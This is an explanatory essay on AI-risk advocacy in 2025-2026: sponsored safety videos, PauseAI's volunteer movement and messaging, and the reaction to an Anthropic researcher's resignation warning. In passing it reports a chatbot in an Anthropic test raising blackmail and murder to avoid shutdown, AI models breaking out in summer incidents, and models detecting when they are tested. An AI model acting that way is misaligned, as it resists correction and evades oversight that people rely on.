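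Views are a poor measure because someone who leaves after ten seconds still counts as a view. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen compared makers of AI safety videos by minutes watched per dollar spent, adjusting for who was watching and how well the video conveyed the message. These adjustments depend on judgement and can change the ranking.

Suppose a campaign pays $60,000 for a video that gets 1.6 million views, and the average viewer watches for five minutes. The campaign gets 8 million minutes of viewing at three-quarters of a cent each. If only a third of the video is about the danger, the relevant minutes cost just over two cents each, which is still very cheap. But if one viewer in a thousand then emails a lawmaker, the video produces 1,600 emails, which would win about one supporter at ControlAI's British rate. The video is therefore a very poor way to recruit lawmakers. It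 could be worth the money only for its effect on the public, and minutes watched do not show whether anybody changed their mind.

Paying for attention also rewards exaggeration. ControlAI is careful in Parliament, yet one of its collaborations was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about a chatbot that, during a test at Anthropic, raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent its shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but people who see only the title won't learn that the murder was part of a test.

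### What viewers should know

A sponsor pays partly for the trust that viewers have in a presenter. Hank Green, the best known of ControlAI's partners, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposite view seriously and wants his audience to hear both. Presenting a sponsor's argument under a clear label is not dishonest. But the label only tells viewers who paid, and many will assume that Green also agrees with the argument.

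Other arrangements are harder for viewers to notice. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their posts were about AI's effects on society. Because no sponsor pays for a particular video, a creator might think there is nothing to disclose, but viewers would probably want to know about the condition.

The AI industry also pays for reach. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) accuses Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, of promoting its arguments to left-leaning audiences through undisclosed influencer advertisements on TikTok and Instagram. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, but its account relies on an investigation by the journalist Taylor Lorenz in *WIRED*. If the account is right, these advertisements are worse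 than anything described above, because viewers did not know they were watching advertising.

Companies can also outbid the campaigners. Aftermath cites a report that Microsoft and Google paid individual creators $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months, presumably to promote their products. One such deal would use up four to six months of the Future of Life Institute's planned video budget. Campaigners are unlikely to outspend the companies, so they have a practical as well as an ethical reason to be the side that always tells viewers who is paying and what the payer wants.

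## PauseAI: organising volunteers and training them to persuade

PauseAI relies on volunteers for much of the work that ControlAI pays staff and YouTubers to do. It wants governments to sign a treaty pausing the training of the most powerful AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In a 2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes write that the group spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. In that time its volunteers set up groups in more than 15 countries.

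### From a chat server to a federation

Joep Meindertsma, then 31, founded PauseAI in May 2023 and ran it from the Dutch city of Utrecht. He told Meaker (2023), in *Safety First*, that he cried every other day and that each goodbye to his parents or friends felt like it could be the last. He recruited people through Discord, an online chat service. Members began handing out leaflets or contacting politicians in their own countries. Some of these efforts grew into national chapters, and others ended when one or two people moved away or got busy.

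In September 2025 PauseAI announced that it had over 600 members and a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and that it was hiring for four paid posts. That December, Maxime Fournes became chief executive, and a small paid team replaced a leadership group of about twenty, whose meetings had drawn different people each time. Fournes, a former AI engineer, had volunteered for PauseAI for two years, mostly building the French chapter.

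PauseAI's chapters run their own campaigns but must adopt the same mission, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Chapters may add to these documents but not contradict them, and the global team can withdraw a chapter's right to use the PauseAI name. Volunteer teams also work across borders on jobs such as software and welcoming new members.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with three employees. Its founder, Holly Elmore, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* that the 2023 pause letter showed her an approach nobody was trying. PauseAI US holds its own training conference in Washington and sends volunteers to meet congressional staff.

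### From first contact to running a group

PauseAI describes the route it wants newcomers to take, roughly as follows:

1. Someone hears about PauseAI and visits its website, where every page is meant both to inform visitors and to steer them towards joining.
2. They fill in a form about where they live and how they could help, and receive an invitation to the Discord server.
3. Experienced volunteers write to them and suggest a team.
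4. They sign an agreement and start work.

A few volunteers go on to found local groups. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with the new organiser, travels to their city and helps hand out leaflets. The new group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if its leader leaves. About 200 people a month applied to volunteer in the first half of 2026, more than PauseAI could take in.

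Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads the German chapter, thought as a student that superintelligence was at least 50 years away. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* reports that he changed his mind about two years ago after working with AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of biological molecules. He gave up his doctorate to become an activist. Another volunteer, a software developer, saw a video from a PauseAI training conference in January 2026, attended the next conference in February and had left his job by March. He had never met anyone in person who shared his worry until the conference.

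### The six-hour email

In the comments under da Rui and Fournes's appeal, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia who works in IT automation described learning to lobby. The volunteer's first email to a politician took about six hours to write. At their first meeting, a staffer said that advanced AI wasn't the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised the subject. This seemed implausible to the volunteer, who had seen surveys in which four-fifths of people were worried about AI. They left confused and demoralised, and only later realised that people can worry about an issue without ever writing to their MP.

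PauseAI's Australian chapter now starts new volunteers with sample emails, and members compare the replies they get. The chapter tells them that contacting their MP at all matters more than the wording. An experienced member can join a volunteer's first meeting or discuss it with them afterwards, and anyone who doesn't feel up to a meeting can send someone else. An MP's office offered one Tasmanian a meeting after a single letter, and a founder of the chapter was asked to attend instead.

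Comparing replies is an easy way to learn, but it can mislead. An MP who was already interested in AI may answer a bad email warmly, and volunteers may then copy it. They would learn more by sending each of two versions to MPs chosen at random.

Another founder, a maths teacher with no political connections, says that fifty people close to politicians would do this work much better, but that in Australia those people aren't doing it.

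### What volunteers learn to say

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells members to defer to experts, use simple language and show their emotions. Citing experts did poorly in several message tests, though ControlAI found it useful with MPs. PauseAI also tells members to stress uncertainty, and not to say that AI will take over or name the year when human-level AI will arrive, because it considers a significant chance of disaster reason enough to act. This is good advice for calibrated communication, but many professional campaigners don't follow it.

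The strategy also forbids "tactical self-censorship", which means hiding how worried one is to seem credible. Members don't always follow this rule. Someone who attended PauseAI's London march in February 2026 complained that the speaker never mentioned extinction.

Other advice puts more pressure on the listener. Members are advised to make people feel responsible by saying there are "no adults in the room". This may correct a false belief that someone else is dealing with the problem, but guilt is not evidence that the problem is real. PauseAI's *Take action* tells readers that they are now among the few people aware of AI risks and that their actions matter more than they think. This is flattering, and it no longer fits the polls, in which most people say they are worried.

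Volunteers can also read PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, which explains why listeners dismiss the danger: the world has never ended, fiction has taught people to expect a happy ending, technology has mostly been good for them, and nobody likes to think about dying. PauseAI therefore advises members to be patient with people who laugh and to remember that doubters may not have seen the same information.

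The patience is welcome, but the explanation is one-sided because it attributes disbelief to psychology and belief to the facts. On this account, people who call the movement a cult or a conspiracy find those ideas comforting. A member who accepts this can dismiss any objection as fear, even a correct one.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, handled the same suspicion better in September 2026. He told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that suspecting a marketing stunt was "totally understandable", but that many leading scientists accept the risk.

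### Why so few people march

| Date | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first protest | A handful |
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, outside Google DeepMind | 2 |
| February 2026 | London march past AI companies' offices | About 300, or 500 |
| November 21, 2026 | London march | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |

Mills (2026) gives the higher figure for November in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the February march at about 300 people, while a list of posts by PauseAI puts it at around 500. Half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, so if the lower figure is right, PauseAI probably brought about 150 people.

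Turnout has grown quickly from almost nothing but is still tiny compared with the number of people who say they are worried. Foot reported that tens of thousands had signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. If that means at least 20,000 people, at most one in twenty of them marched in November.

This is partly because AI is a low priority for the public. It is also because marching takes up a person's Saturday, and one more marcher in a crowd of 1,000 doesn't make it any more impressive to a minister.

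Fournes draws another explanation from his years in quantitative finance. Fund managers can blame the market when everyone loses money, but they lose clients if they are the only ones losing. Similarly, someone who picks an empty restaurant for a date looks more foolish if it turns out to be bad than someone who picks a crowded one. People who worry about extinction may likewise wait for others to speak first. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement hoped to break that silence.

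Friends may matter more than arguments or courage in getting people to protest. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and experience of organising, rather than stronger convictions. If AI protests work the same way, strangers who sign up online after a frightening news story are among the least likely to march.

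Some people may also agree with the demand but not want to be linked with PauseAI. In September 2025 a little over 700 people had signed its statement calling for a pause. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, published a month later, soon reached 100,000 signatures, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. A reader of the funding appeal blamed the gap on PauseAI's reputation. Fournes blamed it on PauseAI's reach, since the institute spent $17 million in 2024. That is about 85 times PauseAI's average annual spending, and the institute got about 140 times as many signatures, so money could explain much of the gap. But Fournes also said that prominent scientists such as Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI, so reputation explains some of it.

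### The case for paying for a movement

The funding appeal argues roughly like this:

1. A good briefing can convince a lawmaker that AI is dangerous, but acting on that belief is politically costly.
2. The cost falls once the lawmaker can see that many voters care.
3. Many voters do care, but nobody has organised them.
4. A sudden event could briefly make a pause possible, and only an organisation that already exists can use the opportunity.
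5. So funders should pay for one now.

Some evidence supports the first step. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's Brussels conference that she agreed but needed more public support. ControlAI's experience also fits, since the British government still won't back a ban even though more than a hundred lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement. But PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes a different obstacle: politicians lack information and haven't absorbed the danger emotionally. If so, more briefings might be a better use of the money than a mass movement. After a reader pointed to a one-off government ban on the AI model Fable, Fournes also conceded that policymakers sometimes act without public pressure.

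PauseAI's main tool doesn't fit the second step very well. Da Rui and Fournes say that letters impress representatives because the writers have taken time to find out whom to contact and think about what to say. In 2026 PauseAI introduced Activoice, which lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. It will probably produce many more emails, but each will be weaker evidence that the sender cares than an email that took six hours to write.

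The appeal lists what PauseAI has achieved on its small budget. Its German chapter briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed a statement that the chapter wrote. Twelve chapters took part in a campaign that sent thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large, effective movement in under two years.

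According to the appeal, money would run out in October 2026. Fournes later reported a donation that would cover about two more months, and a plan to go back to relying on volunteers if no more money came.

The sudden event came in September, before the new money. In a post headed "Crunch Time is Now", Fournes told supporters to spend the next few days only contacting journalists and policymakers, protesting and speaking out. The wave of sign-ups that followed supports the claim that interest can surge without warning. It is less clear whether PauseAI achieved anything with that interest. The November march was perhaps three times the size of February's, but no government has agreed to a pause.

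### What the achievements show

Most of the items on PauseAI's list are activities, such as thousands of emails and a conference. These show that people worked hard, but a funder also needs to know what the work achieved. PauseAI couldn't even count how many people took part in its campaigns until it introduced Activoice.

PauseAI's British chapter had said that writing briefing notes and speeches for a parliamentary debate put it in a "strong position" with MPs. When a reader asked how it knew, the chapter replied in *One year of PauseAI UK* that it believed three MPs had used its notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed an amendment that the chapter had suggested. Another did not propose it, but still answered the chapter's messages. The result is modest, but outsiders can check it.

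In the chapter's open letter to Google DeepMind, sixty politicians accused the company of breaking a safety commitment. Press coverage established that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though the company could have planned this anyway.

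At least one claim in the appeal seems to be wrong. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who joined the February march because of AI's current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards. Someone who was there remembered people at each table listing their concerns, but nobody seeming to change their mind. The organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

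Another reader, who largely approved of PauseAI's strategy, hadn't donated because companies are developing the most advanced AI in the United States and China, where the global organisation doesn't operate. The reader guessed that a treaty is three times as likely to succeed if it starts with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for that number. Australian volunteers replied that their country has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China, so it could propose terms that neither would see as surrender. They also can't lobby Congress as constituents, so their only alternative to lobbying the Australian government is not lobbying at all.

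Critics have also doubted the method. One, in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, argues that activists are copying climate protests without the scientific consensus that climate protesters have, as if Extinction Rebellion had started in the mid-nineteenth century. *Go Mobilize*, which draws lessons from protests against genetically modified crops, described a lack of political allies as AI protesters' main weakness. The protesters now have some allies, including the MPs and peers who support a ban.

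### The break with PauseAI US

Holly Elmore believes it is wrong to work for an AI company or to defend one, and she says so on social media. She has said that her posts represent the worldview of PauseAI US. One critic, who works on AI safety, says she compared him to a supporter of slavery after he attended a conference where Anthropic employees were present. Another reader looked up the exchange and thought the critic's post had sounded friendly to the companies. The critic says that post was a joke.

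PauseAI US's development director replied that people who join AI companies otherwise hear mostly praise, so it is useful for someone to tell them they are doing harm. The critic asked him directly whether he endorsed the personal attacks, but he didn't say.

The funding appeal described PauseAI US as a distinct organisation with a different approach. The critic called this less than candid, with some justification, since PauseAI's website listed Elmore as part of its own leadership team in November 2025. Later in 2026 the global organisation publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders. Its email to supporters appears in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The organisation said that members should criticise harmful actions but not people's character, because attacking character conflicts with its commitment to nonviolence.

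Many readers supported the break but not the reason for it. Actions are some of the best evidence of character, and people need to discuss both when deciding whether to trust the head of an AI company with dangerous technology. Several readers also objected to treating criticism as a kind of violence. One suggested that organisations should stick to facts they can verify, such as a broken promise, and leave judgements of character to individuals. That seems a better rule than PauseAI's, because members quickly start repeating an organisation's judgements without checking them.

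Elmore's defenders argued that harsh moral judgements widen the Overton window, so that milder criticism sounds reasonable. When someone asked for evidence, one defender cited personal observation, and another reader mentioned a rough consensus among scholars of social movements but had little confidence in it. There is some evidence that the approach also does harm. One person had hesitated to join the British chapter because they thought it approved of Elmore's approach. Yudkowsky said that in the global organisation's place he would be "frantic" to cut ties and would probably change its name to do it.

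### Campus groups and courses

Students who worry about AI can also join a campus group or take a course, but most of these prepare people for research or policy work. Organisations such as BlueDot, which runs courses, and MATS, which places people with research mentors, recruit for careers in the field. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cites large communities at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Carnegie Mellon University, but finds that the field has done very little activism or coalition-building.

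PauseAI also targets students in its communication strategy, describing them as smart, open-minded people with time to spare. They may be harder to convince than PauseAI expects. Kestin and Soares report that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters polled in July 2023. The surveys were a year apart, so the gap may have other causes.

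Doubt about the risk is probably less of a problem for a course than for a protest group. A student who finishes a course and decides that the risk is 1% has still learned how language models work, and may go on to do useful research. A PauseAI organiser who reaches the same conclusion has little reason to stay. But researchers have a stake in their conclusions too. Someone whose salary comes from a grant to prevent catastrophe loses something by deciding that catastrophe is unlikely, and someone who takes a job at an AI company has a reason to decide that the company is careful.

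### Keeping a shared belief open to challenge

The psychology page says that most people who learn about the danger carry on as if they hadn't, because nobody around them is talking about it. It recommends joining a group partly because an active community counteracts this. That is probably true, but a community would also keep people acting on a false belief. Like-minded people who talk mainly to each other also tend to become more extreme. If a volunteer feels more certain after six months of weekly calls, new evidence about AI may explain only part of the increase.

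Someone who has given up a doctorate or a job for the cause would find it painful to conclude that the danger was small, which makes it harder to reconsider. The movement's vocabulary adds to the difficulty, because members who come to share its view call themselves "AGI-aware", which implies that everyone else is unaware.

PauseAI does invite some disagreement. It publishes a list of counterarguments, has an anonymous form for criticism and tells chapters to welcome people whose opinions differ. It removed the word "temporary" from its statement because some people thought the word implied a short pause, and it told signatories they could withdraw their names. Members also challenge each other's plans. When one volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague with experience of climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them for greenwashing.

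Nearly all of this is about tactics. Da Rui and Fournes list five ways the movement could fail, including a takeover by people with other aims and an association with violence, but not the possibility that AI is less dangerous than PauseAI believes. PauseAI's *Core Messaging and Talking Points*, which is based on a longer document of claims that "define what we believe", sets out what every representative must be able to explain. Spokespeople need an agreed message, but a member who doubts a claim that defines the group may feel that they no longer belong. The communication strategy also advises against spending much time on committed opponents or "AI geeks". This saves effort, but those are the people most likely to know of a serious flaw in the argument.

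Miller took seriously the objection that even a well-meant mass movement can do harm, calling it "probably the best argument against PauseAI". He answered that leaving AI companies to carry on is riskier still, and pointed to the abolitionists and the suffragettes. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore describes confusing OpenAI's usage policy with its guiding document and half convincing herself, by repeating the mistake, that the company had done something much worse than it had. When she found out, she spent hours tracking down the places where she had repeated it to correct them.

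PauseAI could check its members' beliefs more systematically with little effort. It could survey them anonymously once a year, asking for their P(doom) and what finding would lower it, and publish the answers. If nobody could name such a finding, or if estimates rose every year whatever happened in AI, members would have reason to suspect that the group was shaping their views. PauseAI could also give a well-informed sceptic an hour at each training conference, which would at least prepare volunteers for the questions MPs ask.

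None of this would help someone who is afraid of losing their friends. Members such as the software developer knew nobody who shared their worry until they found PauseAI, so admitting doubts could mean losing those friends. Members would find it easier to voice doubts if chapters still invited former members to the pub.

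## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the weight of insider warnings

A wave of people signed up to PauseAI in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon, aged 27, published seven posts on X. On the evening of September 8, he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In a later post he said the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

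Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of a race, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the work fake.

Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that he also said the risk from present models is low. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety lead, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

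More replies followed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists nine experts who spoke out within 72 hours. Its headline describes all of them as warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon", but some made weaker claims. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that nobody has a viable scientific plan for AI that improves itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but saw several ways for AI to go badly. In the same week, former Google DeepMind scientist Jonathan Richard Schwarz said he had left because of a different concern, the concentration of power in AI companies.

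On September 13 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, notes that Amodei and Coxon disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had written that a solution might need a temporary ban on improving models. In an essay published the day before the interview, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

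Politicians reacted within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the warning "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty. But some of the apparent response was already under way. Bernie Sanders had announced his bill to ban superintelligence the week before, and Alex Sobel introduced his in Parliament on the day Coxon resigned.

### Similar warnings that few people saw

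Researchers had resigned with public warnings before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how many views their posts drew.

| Person and date | What they warned about | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in two days |
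| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 150 million in two days |

Geoffrey Hinton, far better known than any of them, had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk. People cited his warning for years, but it didn't cause anything like this.

Coxon's warning was clearer than Leike's or Sharma's, which may explain some of the extra attention it received. Coxon named the outcome and a date, and said who was afraid of it. Leike complained about his employer's priorities. Sharma blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises" and, as Gizmodo noted, left them mostly undefined. Lichtenberg, however, calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, and paddo argues that the message can't explain the reach of Coxon's warning because others had sent the same one.

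View counts are as poor a measure for Coxon's posts as they are for sponsored videos. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) says that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but one person can view a post several times. By September 13 the first post had 169 million views and 790,000 likes, or about one like for every 200 views.

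### Why this one spread

One explanation for the attention is that Coxon gave up money by leaving. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes him more believable, but it can't explain most of the attention, because the post already had over 115 million views when Axios published the interview.

Confirmation by serving staff fits the timing better. By September 10, Hubinger's reply confirming Coxon's post had 40.2 million views, while the post itself had 24.1 million. So more people may have seen a current Anthropic manager agree that AI could kill everyone than saw Coxon say it. No serving employee had confirmed Leike's or Sharma's warnings on anything like the same scale.

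The summer's incidents must have helped too. Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic announced a similar break-out by its own models. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks the Hugging Face hack gave the public a concrete example of AI going rogue. The reactions of Engagious's August focus groups fit that view. But the July letter from AI company employees also followed the hack and got much less attention, perhaps because it was so mildly worded.

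Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger over data centres. Polls on them shifted from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found 64% of respondents against building them rapidly and 77% worried about electricity rates. People who already resented AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst of them. This would explain why September was a better month for a warning than May 2024, when hardly anyone was protesting about data centres, but not why Coxon's post spread widely when other warnings that month did not.

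The least flattering explanation for everyone involved is the availability cascade, a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People judge how plausible something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so when someone voices a fear and others repeat it, each repetition makes it seem more plausible and leads to more repetition. The process can start by accident, such as which large account shares a post first. It works equally well for true and false claims, so the size of a cascade isn't evidence for or against the claim. Lichtenberg explains this well, but the same article oddly says "the wisdom of crowds is speaking loudly", even though crowds are wise only when their members judge independently, which people in a cascade don't do.

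According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. The release was therefore at least partly planned, but giving a newspaper a story in advance is ordinary practice and doesn't make the warning insincere.

The replies from staff were a different kind of cascade, which Zvi Mowshowitz called a preference cascade. People start to voice views they had kept private, as the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had hoped. Listeners learn something when Wang reveals what she and her colleagues already thought, but a stranger sharing her post tells them nothing further about AI, though it may feel as if it does.

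Nobody can know how that week would have gone without Hubinger, so how much each factor mattered is guesswork. Confirmation by current staff and the summer's incidents look strongest, because both were new and came before or very soon after the post.

### How far should a listener move?

Hubinger's and Wang's replies are excellent evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at AI companies believe, because both are describing their own opinions. The replies don't settle whether AI will kill everyone.

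A listener can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much a warning should change her mind. She multiplies her starting odds by how many times likelier the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that she starts with a 5% chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. She would expect a warning like Hubinger's 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the warning is three times likelier if the danger is real. Her odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%.

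Then Marks and Wang say much the same. It would be a mistake for her to treat all three warnings as independent and multiply by three each time, which would bring the odds to 27 to 19, or about 59%. The three work for one company, read the same internal research and presumably discuss it with each other. If all three opinions rest on the same information, the second and third add nothing.

| How she treats the three warnings | Odds multiplied by | Her new estimate |
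|---|---|---|
| All rest on the same information | 3 | 14% |
| The second and third each add a little (1.2 times) | 4.3 | 19% |
| Fully independent | 27 | 59% |

The middle row is probably closest to the truth. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, also confirmed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. He worked at a different company but in the same small field.

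Nathan Hamiel makes this point more rudely in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026), calling Coxon's claim preposterous and saying Coxon has been "huffing the fumes" of his surroundings. Insiders can pick up beliefs from each other, but so can their critics, who still have to show that the insiders' beliefs are wrong.

The factor of three also depends on what the insiders know. Axios argues that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, and that is a good reason to listen to them about how capable the models are. But Coxon revealed no secret findings. He told Axios that models can now detect when researchers are testing them, which was already public knowledge. His job was to make models more capable, and he had been at Anthropic for four months, or six weeks according to the political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted in *The Men Who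 Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). Someone who had followed the subject since the 2023 extinction statement already knew that leading researchers were afraid, so Coxon's resignation should hardly have changed their view of the risk.

### The dates got mixed up

Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means by about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Hubinger's 10% therefore covers about six more years than Coxon's sentence, but paddo summarized it as a prediction for "this decade". Coxon said only "could" and gave no probability.

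Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects to repeating a warning like this as if it were a deadline. A forecast needs a clearly defined event. Evidence that AI could help cause a big cyberattack doesn't establish how likely it is to cause extinction. Adding a date also requires arguing that companies will deploy the dangerous system and that it will defeat every safeguard by then. Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" doesn't clearly define the event. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be similarly bad. Marks may have meant a permanent loss of human control, but the phrase should have made that clear.

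Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI company 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had said it about the next generation of aircraft. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, whereas an aircraft engineer's would be based on tests and past crashes.

### Only the most worried resign

People who aren't worried don't resign with a public warning, so the public hears from an unusual group. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting with a warning in a given year if AI is safe, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if it is dangerous. The chance that at least one of them does so is over 99% either way. On these invented numbers, a listener who thought there was a 5% chance that AI is dangerous should still think it is about 5% after learning that somebody resigned.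 She would learn more from the number of such resignations, which should be about five a year if AI is safe and 15 if it is dangerous.

Hubinger's reply is less open to this objection. Journalists would also have reported it if Hubinger, the head of alignment science, had said Coxon was wrong, so his agreement is some evidence that Coxon was right. But people who fear extinction are more likely to go into alignment research.

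Marks's remark about senior staff, if true, would be stronger evidence than any resignation, because senior people usually know more. But Anthropic's most senior people may be worried because the people who founded the company already were. The founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented Anthropic as the more careful company. The companies could settle part of this question by letting an outsider survey all their technical staff anonymously and publish their estimates of the risk.

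### Were the warnings marketing?

Benthall points out that the warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's offering was weeks away and could have valued the company at $2 trillion, according to Axios. On this view, the warnings could attract investors, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Critics add that frightened governments may pass rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

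This is a weak account of Coxon's motives. He gave up his Anthropic shares and told people that the company was behaving irresponsibly. He still owns OpenAI shares, but he accused OpenAI of the same thing. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he and his colleagues were "actually just fucking scared", and that he would give up his own shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Thomas loses no money by saying this unless someone offers him that trade.

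The objection is stronger when it doesn't assume anyone is lying, because a company can employ sincerely frightened people and still profit from their fear. Amodei's agreement with Coxon did Anthropic little harm, and it let him sound candid while the company kept building AI. Listeners seem to have been wary of people in his position. In a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

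The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that the staff mean what they say and is angry with them for it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport), he argues that the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restrictions. He doesn't think such agents can become superintelligent, but he expects them to do a great deal of harm. He wants the companies to stop building them and thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing so. Separating these agents from other products may be harder than he suggests, because customers also want agents that can work unattended for a long time. Newport called for Congress to act in response to a warning about extinction, though the warning didn't persuade him that extinction was likely.

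### Fear without a remedy

Forlini complained that Coxon didn't name a project to shut down or a leader who should resign, and produced no emails or screenshots. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing that wasn't public.

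Krietzberg is right, and the word "whistleblower" in Axios's headline was misleading. But Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so he could hardly have produced evidence of misconduct. He feared that the race would force the company to cut corners later.

Forlini's complaint about the missing remedy is only partly fair, since Coxon did mention a temporary ban. He mainly urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down, a request they can act on. The post frightened everyone else who saw it without asking them to do anything. When a friend who reports on the arts asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse, she had no answer from Coxon to pass on. Other people suggested calling legislators. Forlini also sees an advantage in the vagueness, because colleagues could agree with Coxon without having to prove anything.

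### What the polls recorded

Many Americans were worried about AI before Coxon's post. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A Data for Progress poll found that 68% of likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, supported Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The poll came out the day after Coxon's post, so most respondents must have answered before he posted.

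The following week's Politico poll produced the headlines. The 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further, although people who call a risk moderate usually aren't terrified. The ten-point difference between this 63% and the earlier 53% can't be attributed to Coxon, because the two polls asked different questions.

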